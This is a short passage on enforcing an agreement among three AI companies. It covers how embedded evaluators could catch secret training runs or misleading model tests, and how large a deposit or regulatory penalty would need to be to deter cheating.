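A, B and C must also be able to catch one another cheating. A member could train a model secretly, design its tests so that a capable model seems weak, or describe forbidden research as routine maintenance. Embedded evaluators could look for all of this in computing records, internal messages and interviews with staff. If they had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they would discover a six-month run about 74% of the time, but a two-month run only 36%.

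A deposit could deter the shorter run. If a company would gain €3 billion from cheating with a two-month run, and would keep that gain even if the others found out, it must stand to lose more than €8.3 billion for cheating to be unprofitable on average. Few companies would hand over that much to a group of rivals, and the group could lawfully keep a cheat's deposit only if the agreement itself was legal. A regulator could impose a comparable penalty without a deposit by taking away the company's right to sell its models.
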